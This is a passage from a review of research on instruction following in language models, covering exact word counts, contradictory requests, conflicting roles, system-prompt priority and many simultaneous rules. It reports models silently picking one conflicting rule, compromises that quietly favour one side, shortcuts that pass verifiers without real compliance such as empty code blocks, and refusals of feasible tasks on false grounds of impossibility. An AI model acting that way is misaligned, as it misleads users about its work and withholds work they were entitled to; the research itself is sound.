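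The word "avoid" or the negative phrasing doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the fifth and sixth wordings are also negative and did about as well as the first. All three contain the phrase "exactly N words". Zhan and colleagues also tried positive sentences on nine of the models. "Answer using exactly N words" succeeded 54.9% of the time, a longer positive version 48.2%, and a version that put the number at the end 36.7%, nearly as low as the 33.8% for the fourth wording in the same test. Claude Opus 4.8, which had done well with all six wordings, fell from 80.7% to 35.7% when the number came last.

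The terse instruction "Use no word count except N" lowered the success rate the most, to 18.7%. Asked for the chemical symbol of gold in five words, GPT-5.5 had answered "Gold's chemical symbol is Au", but with this wording it wrote just "Au". Claude Opus 4.8 also dropped from first place to fifth, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved into first, so a ranking based on one phrasing could be misleading.

#### How people read the instructions

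The strange wordings might confuse people too, so the team asked five people what some of them meant. All five always took both the plain version and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" to require exactly N words, but the models did worse with the second (36.9%) than with the plain version (49.2%). People agreed in 90% of their judgments about the fourth wording in the table and "Use no word count except N", so those two may have been slightly ambiguous.

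This check is useful, but it doesn't compare performance, because the five people interpreted the instructions and didn't write answers. People might read a clumsy sentence correctly and still miscount, or count on their fingers and get nearly everything right.

Counting seems to be a large part of the models' difficulty. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, six of the models succeeded 89.4% of the time with a positive wording and 80.6% with an "avoid" wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 58.3% of the time on exact counts and 100% on the range. But wording also mattered for a rule that required almost no counting, which was to use a given keyword exactly once. The same six models followed this rule 77.4% of the time with a positive wording and 44.3% with an "avoid" wording. In most of the additional failures, the keyword didn't appear at all, as if the models had treated the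 instruction as a ban on the word.

Zhan and colleagues turned reasoning off for GPT-5.5 and capped every output at 120 tokens, so their results are weak evidence of how well a model does when it can draft an answer and count the words before replying. They also left two Gemini models out of the averages. Both wrote about three words whatever the target, possibly because of an error in collecting the replies.

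An upper limit is easier to follow than an exact count, but newer models don't always keep to one. *MA-Bench* (2026) capped long planning documents at 3,000 words. GPT-6 Astra typically wrote about 2,300 words, compared with about 7,100 without a cap, and never reached the limit. Claude Opus 5 typically wrote about 3,700 and reached the limit in 27 of 30 documents. Astra's short documents are safe if a program cuts off everything after word 3,000, but they may waste space that the plan could have used.

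### "In a few sentences" for people and GPT

The closest comparison of people and models on length uses a much vaguer rule than an exact word count. *LLMs Do Not Respond like Survey Respondents*, a set of conference slides by Huang, Sepulvado and colleagues (2024), compares answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with 1,024 answers from AmeriSpeak, a US survey panel.

The survey asked people which problems facing the country and the world they wanted the government to work on in the next year. Half of them got a version that added the phrase "in a few sentences". The researchers used this version with the models when comparing them with people, so only about half of the human answers came from the same wording.

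Even then, the lengths differed considerably in both words and sentences. The human answers also varied much more in readability. A panel member may type a few words and move on, with no penalty for writing one sentence when asked for "a few sentences". The models had no other questions to answer and no time pressure.

In a separate test without people, Huang and colleagues told the models that they were answering a survey with an average response length of 10, 50 or 100 words. The models' answers tended to exceed the average they were given, especially when it was higher. Huang and colleagues conclude that GPT models often don't stick strictly to the prompt. But the prompt gave only the average length of other responses and set no limit, so a 130-word answer would not have broken a rule. The comparison with people shows that models and people wrote differently when asked the same thing,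 but not which came closer to what the survey designers meant by "a few sentences".

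## Requests that contradict themselves

Some requests can't be met by any answer, unlike an exact word count, which models often miss but could hit. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for an email asking a software developer for a product demo. One line of the request requires exactly five sentences, and a later line requires at least ten.

A model can choose one of the numbers and write the email without comment, which is silent partial compliance. It can also flag the contradiction, either by asking which number the user wants or by saying that it is going with five and then writing the email. In the example, GPT-4o wrote an email without mentioning the problem, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet pointed out the contradiction and asked the user to choose.

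The same email must open with "I hope this message finds you well" and also start with an apology. Claude called this a contradiction too, but it is a weaker one, because an email that began "I hope this message finds you well, and I'm sorry to write out of the blue" would arguably do both. *SEIF* (2026), which describes a way to train models to follow instructions, treats rules as conflicting only if no possible answer keeps all of them. A request for one sentence in three paragraphs is contradictory by this standard, but a request for a lot of information under a tight word limit is only difficult. A model can therefore also make the opposite mistake of objecting to a request it could have met.

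### Finding the conflict when asked

He and colleagues started with 100 simple requests for emails, plans, stories, reviews, articles and answers to questions. GPT-4o added rules about content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style, and then wrote new rules that contradicted them. Six of the nine resulting types of conflict are between rules of the same type, such as two lengths, and the other three are between different types, such as a required keyword and a required phrase. Student annotators corrected the results and rewrote doubtful cases, such as "brief" paired with "150–200 words", which don't clearly contradict each other. The requests averaged 139 words even before the team added a conflict, so a reader could easily overlook the conflict.

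To test detection, the team showed each model a request and asked only whether it contained conflicting rules. For each type of conflict, the test mixed up to 100 contradictory requests with 100 sound ones. The score is F1, which combines two shares:

precision = (conflicts correctly reported) ÷ (all conflicts reported)

recall = (conflicts correctly reported) ÷ (all real conflicts)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

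The table gives the average F1 of five models. A model gets an F1 of 100% only if it finds every conflict and raises no false alarms. The other two columns contain the whole numbers that fit the published scores.

| Model | Average F1 | Length conflicts found, out of 100 | False alarms on 100 sound requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.5% | 94 | 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.3% | 95 | 26 |
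| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6% | 90 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 84.9% | 89 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 74.1% | 66 | 2 |

GPT-4o ignored the conflict between five and ten sentences in the example, but when asked, it found about nine in ten conflicts of that kind. Claude 4.5 Sonnet missed almost none, and most of the points it lost were for reporting conflicts in requests that had none.

Some of the scores look better than they are because He and colleagues compare the models with random guessing, which scores about 49%. A model that always answered "yes" would score about 66%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's score was only slightly higher, at 67.1%. Conflicts between different types of rule were harder to find. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 92.7% on conflicts within a type and 74.6% on conflicts between types.

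### Handling the conflict when not asked

The team then gave six models contradictory requests to carry out, with one to six conflicts in each. GPT-4o sorted the 3,600 replies by how the models handled the conflicts, and its labels matched human labels on 98% of a sample of 400.

When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without any warning in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged the problem most often, but only in 45% of cases. It asked the user what to do in 36%, and in 9% it stated how it had resolved the conflict and then answered. DeepSeek-R1 was the best at detecting conflicts but still mostly answered without mentioning them. Qwen2.5 32B also mostly answered without mentioning conflicts, even when there were more than two, although it could then detect a problem almost every time if asked.

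Claude models flagged requests more often when the requests contained more conflicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 32% of requests with one or two conflicts and 64% of those with five or six. This increase could come simply from there being more conflicts to notice, without the model reacting differently to badly broken requests. The model flagged 18% of requests with exactly one conflict. If each conflict independently had an 18% chance of prompting a warning, about 66% of requests with five or six conflicts would get one, close to the actual 64%.

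The models in this test are now old, and some newer ones seem to be more open about conflicts. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or limiting a child's use of a tablet. When a user's requirements could not all be met, most GPT and Claude models explained the problem and offered a workable alternative, and the exceptions were smaller versions. Qwen models, and especially Google's models, more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear.

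The GPT models in this group included GPT-5.6, so OpenAI's models may have improved a lot since GPT-4o. But the tasks also made it easier to point out a contradiction. The models had a tool for asking questions, and another model answered as the user. A budget that doesn't cover a trip is also a more obvious problem than two conflicting sentence counts in a long list of rules.

### Two roles at once

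Instructions can also conflict without strictly contradicting each other. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and medium-sized models two opposed roles at once, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse adviser, or a buyer and a seller. The prompt gave both roles equal standing and included no rule for choosing between them. The models then did ordinary tasks, such as advising whether to bet a day's income on horse races. They also answered a separate question about whether the two roles were compatible.

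| What the reply did | Asked about compatibility | Given a task |
|---|---|---|
| Stated that the roles were incompatible | 33% | 7% |
| Mentioned only a tension between them | 63% | 43% |
| Mentioned neither | 4% | 50% |

The gap is large, but the comparison favors the direct question. Asking whether two opposed roles are compatible strongly hints that they may not be, and any reply that discusses the question will probably mention some tension. A task gives no such hint, and some tasks may have an answer that both advisers could accept, which leaves little conflict to report.

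When a model doesn't mention the conflict, the user can miss that the answer favors one side. In 45% of replies, the model took one side and dropped the other. Another 30% looked like compromises, but about a third of those leaned toward one role. For the buyer and seller, 62% of the compromises favored the buyer. A user who had asked for a balanced view could easily mistake a reply like this for a balanced one.

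The wording of the prompt also affected how the models handled the conflict. They more often gave a separate answer for each role when the prompt named the two roles one after the other ("As A... As B..."). They were more likely to take one side when the prompt blended the roles' traits into a single description. Simple paraphrases of one prompt had much less effect.

### Contradictions about a video

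Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *VCIFBench*, tested harder contradictions with models that take short videos as input. They wrote 100 instructions in which two or three rules can't all be followed together, but removing any one of them makes the rest possible. One type of instruction for a cooking video requires the answer to mention the visible ingredients, but allows nouns to refer only to people and utensils. Detecting the contradiction requires recognizing that an ingredient is neither a person nor a utensil.

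Ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, answered all 100 instructions. Only 60 of the 1,000 answers stated that the rules could not all be met, and 54 of those named every conflicting rule. For 65 of the 100 instructions, none of the ten answers mentioned a conflict.

To see what the models did instead, Xu and colleagues inspected 152 of the 1,000 answers, selected because they were well formed and matched what the video showed. In 92 of these (60.5%), the model followed a convenient part of the instruction and overlooked or broke the rest. That percentage applies only to the selected group, though the group seems typical in how often the models flagged the conflict, which they did in 9 of the 152 answers (5.9%), compared with 6% overall. In eight of those nine, the model suggested a way to repair the instruction, and in the other it declined to go on.

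When an answer showed a clear preference, the model almost always put finishing the task ahead of checking whether it was possible. It also favored rules about what to include over rules about what to leave out in 23 of 25 cases.

These results are weaker evidence than those of He and colleagues that models notice conflicts without mentioning them, because nobody asked the models directly whether the rules conflicted. If a model can't work out that the cooking rules clash, it has nothing to report. No model caught 65 of the conflicts, which suggests that many were hard to see.

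### Earlier and later rules

When a model doesn't point out a contradiction, the order of the rules affects which one it follows. A study by He and colleagues tested this with conflicts about content, keywords and phrases, putting the new rule either before or after the one it contradicted. Models were more likely to follow either rule when it came later.

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found the opposite. They gave 14 open-weight models short tasks with conflicting instructions, such as "Name every field in kebab-case" and "Name every field in snake_case". One instruction came from the user, and the other was labelled as a note saved from an earlier session. When both were in the same message, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and whether reasoning was on. When the instructions were in separate messages, the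 models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time.

The two studies may disagree because they used different models and kinds of rule. The position of the task may matter too. In *ConInstruct* the task usually comes near the start, so a contradictory rule at the end can look like a change of mind. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a line after the task may read as a correction to it, and some of their results fit this. When the conflicting lines were in separate messages, Qwen 3 models followed the later one 17 to 29 percentage points less often if both came before the task. A general rule that models follow the last instruction, or the first, would therefore be wrong for many prompts.

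Very few of these replies mentioned the conflict. A keyword search found a warning or hedge in at most 2.9% of replies for any model. But that figure covers only replies that followed one of the two lines, so it excludes any that asked which to use.

Users can avoid some of this by stating which instruction matters more. When Laddha and colleagues numbered the instructions by priority, the largest Qwen3.5 model followed the higher-priority instruction in 76% of the replies that followed one of them. Turning on reasoning raised this to 95%.

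### When the rules come from different people

The conflicting rules can also come from two parties. A company that builds an app on a chat model usually writes a system prompt, which might require plain text when a user asks for a table. Developers generally train models to give the system prompt priority, so in principle the model should answer in plain text. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, which followed the system prompt in 84.6% of such conflicts on average.

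Results vary widely around that average. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 41 pairs of opposite rules, such as answering in English or in Spanish, and using emojis or avoiding them. When the prompt contained only one rule, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. When the system prompt contained one rule and the user's message contained its opposite, the models followed the system prompt between 10% and 96% of the time.

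Some of that could be an effect of order, since the system prompt always comes first. The team therefore also put both rules in a single user message and calculated the difference:

effect of the system prompt = (share following the rule in the system prompt) − (share following the same rule when it comes first in a user message)

A positive result means that a rule gains authority from being in the system prompt.

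| Model | Effect of the system prompt |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.15 |
| The two Llama models | −0.26 and −0.29 |

Moving a rule into the system prompt made it weaker in the two Llama models and Qwen2.5. Laddha and colleagues found a similar split in newer models. When a rule at the start of the system prompt conflicted with later instructions, every Qwen model failed to follow the rule in most cases. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained to rank the system prompt above the user, followed it in 63% and 76% of cases. The gpt-oss percentages exclude replies in which the model took no action. With those replies included, the smaller model followed the rule 35% of the time and the larger one 51%.

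#### What the numbers inside the model show

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also examined the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B, which followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. They fitted a probe to that state at the end of the prompt to predict which instruction the model would follow. The probe was right 97% of the time, with the two outcomes weighted equally.

The outcome is often easy to predict without looking inside the model, because the model usually follows certain rules over others. A prediction based only on the pair of rules, how forcefully each side worded its instruction and which side gave which rule was right 80% of the time. The model's internals therefore contained information about the outcome that these features of the prompt did not. Probes for Qwen2.5 7B and gpt-oss-20b gave similar results, at 95% and 93%.

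The team then tried to push the model toward the system prompt on four of the pairs by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal state while it wrote. This pattern, an average of four probes (one for each pair), raised the share of coherent answers that followed the system prompt from 13% to 53%. Another pattern separated the two outcomes better but raised the share to only 16%, so a pattern that detects the outcome well may not be effective at changing it.

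Pushing could also distort the answer. In one test, the system prompt required the present tense, while the user asked how to save money on a tight budget and demanded the past tense. The altered model answered in the future tense, writing "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money". The verifier counted this as present tense because it checked mainly for past-tense verbs.

The probe predicts which of the two contradictory rules the model will follow. As the team points out, a model that sometimes follows one and sometimes the other must contain that information somewhere. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model represents the rules as contradictory, or that it detects a problem and withholds it.

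#### One user is a different case

When a company's system prompt conflicts with a user's request, a model can in theory settle the conflict by which of the two ranks higher. It may even be reasonable for the model to follow the system prompt without comment, since the company may not want to discuss its instructions with users. But if one user asks for both five sentences and ten, neither instruction outranks the other. The later one could be a correction or a leftover from an old draft, and only the user knows which.

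The eight models commented on conflicts between the system prompt and the user in 0.3% to 34.3% of replies. Gemma 3 27B had the highest rate by far. It is also the only model for which Balp-Straffon and colleagues report that the software puts the system prompt into the user's message, so both rules appear to come from the same person. That may make an objection more likely, but this is only one model, and the team does not report how often the others commented when both rules were in the user's message.

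### Why models stay silent

One explanation, which researchers have tested fairly well, is that models can't detect the conflict. This doesn't hold for the conflicts in *ConInstruct*, because most of the stronger models found them when asked. It may still be right for many of the video instructions.

A model might also be able to find conflicts but not look for them unless told to. He and colleagues tested whether it would help to add an instruction to check each request for conflicts and ask the user about them. The table shows the results for requests with one conflict and requests with none.

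| Model | Conflicts flagged without the instruction | Conflicts flagged with it | Sound requests questioned with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4% | 84% | 22% |

A single instruction eliminated most failures to mention a conflict, but it also caused false alarms. Suppose 5 in 100 requests contain a conflict. With the instruction, GPT-4o would ask about nearly all of those 5 and about 38 of the 95 sound ones, so roughly eight in nine of its questions would be unnecessary. Ordinary requests have fewer rules than those in this test and would probably cause fewer false alarms. Even so, users may find a model that rarely asks less annoying than one that checks everything.

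The experiment doesn't show what happens without the instruction. The model may never notice the conflict, or it may notice and carry on. GPT-5 mini, for example, worked out that a quiz question had no correct option and chose one anyway. How often models do this with contradictory rules is unknown. Reading the intermediate steps of a model like DeepSeek-R1 would be one way to find out, though a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

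Two other explanations are possible, but none of these studies tested them. The more obvious is that training on verifier scores gives models little reward for objecting and little practice at it. Human raters may also prefer a finished email to a question about it.

One result suggests that such habits are hard to change with a little extra training. Song and colleagues trained Gemma 4 12B on examples of Claude Opus 5 doing everyday tasks. They compared the two models on 23 habits, including how they handle conflicting requirements. On a scale where 1 means identical behavior, their similarity was 0.604 before training and 0.601 or 0.607 afterward, depending on the method. These scores are averages over all 23 habits, so the handling of conflicts could have changed more than the rest.

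A program that sends a request to a model often can't answer questions, so a model that has learned from many such requests might try to answer a contradictory one without asking which rule to follow. It might also treat the later rule as a correction, as people often do in conversation. Both explanations are plausible, but to test them researchers would have to vary whether anyone can reply, or clearly mark the later rule as an addition or a correction.

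### No comparison with people

None of these experiments asked people to answer the contradictory requests. *ConInstruct* had annotators look for contradictions but didn't ask them to write the emails. In Song and colleagues' tasks, a model also played the user.

A person might not ask whether the email should have five sentences or ten. In Góral and colleagues' test, many people chose a wrong sum even though they had room to object, and one of Webson and colleagues' students quietly reinterpreted a question that seemed pointless. But those experiments involved faulty options and odd instructions rather than contradictions, so they can't show what people would do with the email.

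A fair test would have to give people and models the same request, the same chance to object, and the same incentive to ask questions. A freelancer who earns a fixed fee per email has more reason to pick a number without asking than an assistant whose boss will read the result.

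## Many rules at once and rules that cannot all be kept

A model can't follow rules that contradict each other, such as writing an email with exactly five sentences and exactly ten, but it can also fail to follow compatible rules when there are many of them. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, a 2026 paper by Mariya Vasileva, measures how quickly models fail as rules are added. She tested 15 models on her Constraint Saturation Evaluation, which gave them between one and twelve rules at a time and used a verifier to check each rule.

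The rules belong to 36 types. In one sample prompt, the task is to write a short essay about renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter e or any word longer than eight letters, and with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Other rules require every sentence to be longer than the one before, or the text to include its own correct word count. A program draws the rules at random and rejects combinations it recognizes as impossible.

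Vasileva reports two scores:

per-rule pass rate = (rules kept) ÷ (all rules given)

all-rules pass rate = (answers that keep every rule) ÷ (all answers)

The per-rule rate and the all-rules rate can differ widely. If ten answers each keep three of their four rules, the per-rule rate is 75% and the all-rules rate is 0%. The table gives the per-rule rate for six of the models, and its last column gives the number of rules at which the all-rules rate first fell below 50%.

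| Model | 1 rule | 4 rules | 8 rules | 12 rules | All-rules rate below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 rules |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 rules |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 rules |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 77.6% | 55.5% | 24.5% | 14.4% | 3 rules |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 rules |
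| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 16.9% | 14.7% | 11.8% | 1 rule |

Twelve of the 15 models fell below 50% at three rules or fewer. Vasileva concludes that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six rules, but that describes only the two best models, and 50% is a low bar for reliability. With six rules, GPT-5.5 kept 85.8% of the rules, so at most 85.8% of its answers kept all six.

The ranking also depends on how much a model may write. Most models had a limit of 4,096 tokens, while Claude Opus 4.7 had 16,384. With the smaller limit it would have ranked tenth instead of second. A larger limit also raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold from three rules to five.

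### From 41% to 5.7%

Averaged over the 15 models, the per-rule rate closely follows a simple formula, in which k is the number of rules:

per-rule pass rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

Each added rule reduces the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. With eight rules, that gives 72.0% × 0.922^7, or about 41%, which matches the measured rate. But only 5.7% of answers kept all eight rules.

Vasileva explains the difference by assuming that each rule fails independently, so the chance of keeping all of them is the product of the separate chances. For the average model, a 0.41 chance of keeping each of eight rules gives less than a 0.1% chance of keeping them all, but the actual rate was more than 50 times higher.

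Much of the gap comes from averaging very different models. GPT-5.5 kept 80.2% of its rules at this level, so if keeping each rule were independent, it would keep all eight 17% of the time (0.802^8). The same calculation for Llama 3.1 405B gives 0.1%. The average of these results across all 15 models is about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three quarters of that.

The rules also differ in difficulty. Over all prompts, models avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time but correctly stated their own word count only 13% of the time. This difference would raise the all-rules rate only if easy rules tended to appear in the same prompts. When a program draws rules at random, prompts with many easy rules and prompts with many hard ones balance out. But the program rejected about 82% of eight-rule combinations, so the draws were not completely random, and the mix of rules may explain a little of the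 gap.

The rest probably comes from failures that occur together. According to an appendix to the paper, models kept all eight rules about 4 percentage points more often than they would have if failures were independent, and all twelve about 1 point more often. Some rules depend on the same feature of the text. An answer with the wrong number of sentences can break both a sentence-count rule and a rule that the first letters of the sentences spell a word. A refusal can also break many rules at once. When failures are concentrated in a few answers, more of the other answers keep every rule.

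The same appendix reports a 26-point advantage with a single rule. The comparison seems to use each rule's average over all prompts, including those with twelve rules, and models do better than that average when they have only one rule to follow. The advantage can't come from rules helping each other, since there is only one. Vasileva also treats it as an artifact and not as a sign of greater care.

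### Whether the rules get in each other's way

Vasileva found almost no pairs of rules that interfered with each other, so choosing rules that go well together would probably do little to improve the results. For most pairs, failing one rule was only weakly related to failing the other. The strongest links were between rules that depend on the same feature, such as the number of sentences.

In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) gave older models between two and ten rules and found that the share of rules Llama 3.3 70B followed fell from 88% to 66% as rules were added. They attribute part of the fall to "soft conflicts", pairs of rules that are hard but not impossible to follow together, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any.

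To measure conflict among a prompt's rules, researchers gave a model each pair of rules separately and counted how often it broke at least one. The prompt's conflict score is the sum of these failure rates divided by the number of rules. The average score rose from 0.24 with two rules to 2.03 with ten.

That increase is weaker evidence than it seems, because with ten rules each rule has nine partners instead of one, so the score rises even if the pairs are no harder. Dividing by the number of partners gives 0.24 for two rules and 0.23 for ten. Ordinary mistakes would produce about the same score, since a model that keeps each of two rules 88% of the time, independently of the other, breaks at least one of them 23% of the time. Soft conflicts do exist, as in the 300-word example, but the scores don't show that they cause much of the decline.

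In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) used the same writing task with up to ten compatible rules. According to an automated check, 57% of answers followed every rule when there were five, and 21% did when there were ten. If each rule had stayed as easy to follow, the rate with ten rules would have been about 33% (0.57²). So individual rules probably became harder to follow as more were added, though the longer sets may also have contained harder rules.

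An LLM judge missed most of this decline. GPT-4o rated 82% of the five-rule answers and 66% of the ten-rule answers as fully compliant.

The number of rules a model can handle also depends on what counts as a rule. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini very simple rules, each requiring it to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the number fell to 18 or 19. These figures show there is no fixed limit of five or six instructions, though they don't measure how often the model got the whole text right.

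Even simple rules become hard to follow all at once when there are enough of them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of program-checked rules from 10 to 160. According to Kutomanov's review of the results, by 80 rules almost every answer from all five models broke at least one, whatever the format of the list.

### Rules added during a conversation

Users often add rules one at a time. Xu and colleagues tested this in *ComplexIF* with conversations of four to ten user messages, scoring only the final answer. In one conversation, the user first asks for a poem in which an explanation follows every quoted phrase. Two messages later, the user adds that every sentence must start with the last word of the previous sentence.

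Claude Opus 4.6 applied both rules in its final version, but it ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", so the verifier failed the whole poem. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept both rules. The table gives the results for 1,245 such tasks.

| Number of rules | Per-rule rate, 14 models | All-rules rate, 14 models | All-rules rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro | All-rules rate, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
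| 1 | 33.4% | 33.4% | 59.3% | 40.7% |
| 2 | 40.1% | 20.5% | 42.5% | 27.6% |
| 3 | 37.6% | 12.5% | 31.6% | 15.3% |

Here too, the all-rules rates were higher than they would be if failures were independent, by 3 points on average with two rules and 6 points with three. Xu and colleagues think some tasks make every rule in them hard to keep, so failures cluster in those tasks.

Unlike in Vasileva's test, the per-rule rate did not fall as rules were added. This may be because the team kept a task only if a strong model had met all its rules in at least one of eight attempts. A set of three hard rules is less likely to pass that filter than one hard rule, so the remaining three-rule tasks may contain easier rules. The filter also shows that nearly every task can be done, whereas Vasileva's program rules out known conflicts but doesn't produce a solution for each remaining prompt.

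Conversation length made no detectable difference to how often models kept rules, and they kept rules from the first message as often as more recent ones. That may not hold for much longer conversations. Kutomanov describes a test called SEQUOR in which models had to follow rules through 50 turns. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with one rule and by more than 38% with several.

A newer model is sometimes only slightly better than the one before it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all the rules in 26.2% of the *ComplexIF* tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 25.6%. OpenAI's models improved much more in Vasileva's test, where the share of answers that kept every rule rose from 18.8% for GPT-5.2 to 64.2% for GPT-5.5.

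### Shortcuts and second attempts

Some answers keep a rule in a way that no user would want. One of Vasileva's rules requires the first sentence to have as many words as the last, the second as many as the second-to-last, and so on. In one example with seven sentences, Claude Opus 4.7 drafted, counted and revised, but two of its three pairs still differed by one word. Llama 3.1 405B passed by writing four sentences and then repeating the first three in reverse order, which made the lengths match.

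This is over-compliance, and it was common for a few rules. Among the answers that passed a rule requiring code blocks, 82.4% contained empty ones. The essays get worse without losing points, like the explanations that got shorter when models had to avoid commas.

Vasileva also tested ways to raise the number of rules a model can handle, trying each method on three models. Telling models to plan before writing did not help. Asking them to check and revise their answers raised GPT-5.5's threshold from seven rules to eight but did not raise Claude Opus 4.7's. Letting other models try five times raised their thresholds by up to two rules. That was only about two fifths of the improvement they would have shown if the attempts had been independent, because the models tended to fail the same prompts again.

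Elder and colleagues got similarly modest results with ten rules. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote each answer five times, and an LLM judge picked the best version. This raised the per-rule rate from 66% to 70%. A program that picked the version with the fewest real violations raised it to 75%, so the judge's gain was small partly because it often chose the wrong version.

### Which rule gives way

Vasileva also gave the models 444 prompts with rules that provably cannot all be kept. She wrote 19 contradictions by hand and used each with three topics, making 57 prompts. The other 387 seem to have started as ordinary prompts, since an appendix lists only 57 impossible ones in the original set. The table shows results for some of the hand-written contradictions.

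| Conflict | Rule kept more often | Rule kept less often |
|---|---|---|
| The required words contain the banned letter | Required words, 73–100% | Letter ban, 0–7% |
| The text must contain certain numbers but no digits | Ban on digits, 84–91% | Required numbers, 0% |
| Sentences must alternate between short and long but also get steadily longer or shorter | Alternating lengths, 56% | Steady change, 7% |
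| The animals in a ranking puzzle all contain the banned letter r | Correct ranking, 33% | Letter ban, 7% |
| Each sentence must start with the last word of the one before, but no word may appear twice | Linked sentences, 62% | No repeated words, 2% |

Vasileva derives three priorities from these results. When rules conflict, models favor a required word over a ban on a letter, a prohibition over a requirement, and a natural sentence pattern over an artificial one. The first priority barely changed when she added two to six other rules that caused no conflict.

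The rule that is kept is usually the easier one to keep, so these priorities don't necessarily mean that the models chose between the rules. A required word has to appear only once, while a banned letter anywhere in the essay breaks the ban. An essay may contain no digits even without a ban, and ordinary prose often mixes short and long sentences. This difference in difficulty would also explain why, when rules conflicted, the models kept the ban on digits but broke the ban on letters.

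The last two rows of the table fit this explanation less well, because ranking animals takes more work than avoiding a letter. Vasileva suggests that models work on the harder rule and then keep the result. But each of these findings is based on three prompts, and she notes that the findings need to be repeated. In the animal puzzle, no answer could keep both rules and the two percentages add up to 40%, so about 60% of answers kept neither. The ban on r is also hard to keep in any English text, including an objection, since the word "letter" contains an r.

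The scoring can also count an objection as a choice of one rule over another. Suppose a model replies that it can't write "telephone" without using the letter e. The reply contains both the required word and the banned letter, so the verifiers record that the model followed the rule requiring the word and broke the ban on the letter. The paper doesn't report how many replies pointed out the conflict, so we can't tell from these results whether models were as silent about impossible rules as they were about the contradictory emails.

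### Declining a letter ban or slipping

Vasileva sorted failures only for letter bans, grouping them by what the model did. The table gives the counts for seven models and leaves out a few failures caused by how the program handled capital letters.

| Model | Failures | Declined and used the letter in the explanation | Tried and slipped | Restated the rule using the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
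| GPT-5.2 | 493 | 443 | 50 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 431 | 397 | 34 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 50 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 204 | 56 | 144 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 146 | 28 | 72 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 628 | 3 | 566 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 511 | 0 | 511 | 0 |

The OpenAI models mostly declined, while Llama and DeepSeek almost always wrote the essay and used the letter anyway. That failure is harder to notice than a refusal, because the user has to search the essay for the letter.

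Whether declining is helpful depends on whether the explanation is true. If a required word contains the banned letter, a reply that points this out is flagging, and the user can correct the request. If the essay is possible, a reply that calls it impossible is a refusal with a false reason. The effect is similar to evasion, since the model avoids the task and the user may wrongly blame the request, though it isn't strictly evasion because the model openly declines. Saying "I may not manage this" would be more accurate than claiming that nobody could.

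Many of the refusals seem to have been the unhelpful kind. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro each refused roughly 40% of the prompts that Vasileva counts as possible, and these refusals made up about half of their failures. GPT-5.5 failed less often and refused only about 6% of these prompts, which accounted for 17% of its failures. Some of the refusals may still have been justified, since 387 impossible prompts got past the program at first and a few more may remain among those counted as possible.

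Refusals may account for part of the fall in GPT-5.4 Pro's per-rule pass rate, from 77.6% with one rule to 24.5% with eight, if the model declined more often as the list grew. A refusal can also pass some rules by accident, such as a ban on digits or on a particular word. These are among the rules that held up best when Vasileva added others.

An audit of an earlier run with 30 types of rule seems to support a different account of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures. In that run, 78% of its failures on letter bans came from notes it added to otherwise successful essays. For example, it would write a whole essay without a j and then add, "Note: I wrote this without using the letter 'j' anywhere". The verifier found the j in the note and failed the answer.

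The two results can both be right. In the later run, models had to put their essays between special markers, and the program checked only the text between them. Because it ignored notes outside the markers, most of the successful essays previously counted as failures would now pass, while the refusals would still fail. The later run was also more than four times as large, which could explain why it contains so many refusals. But the paper does not score the same answers both ways, so the model may also have behaved differently in the two runs.

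### No human scores for these rules

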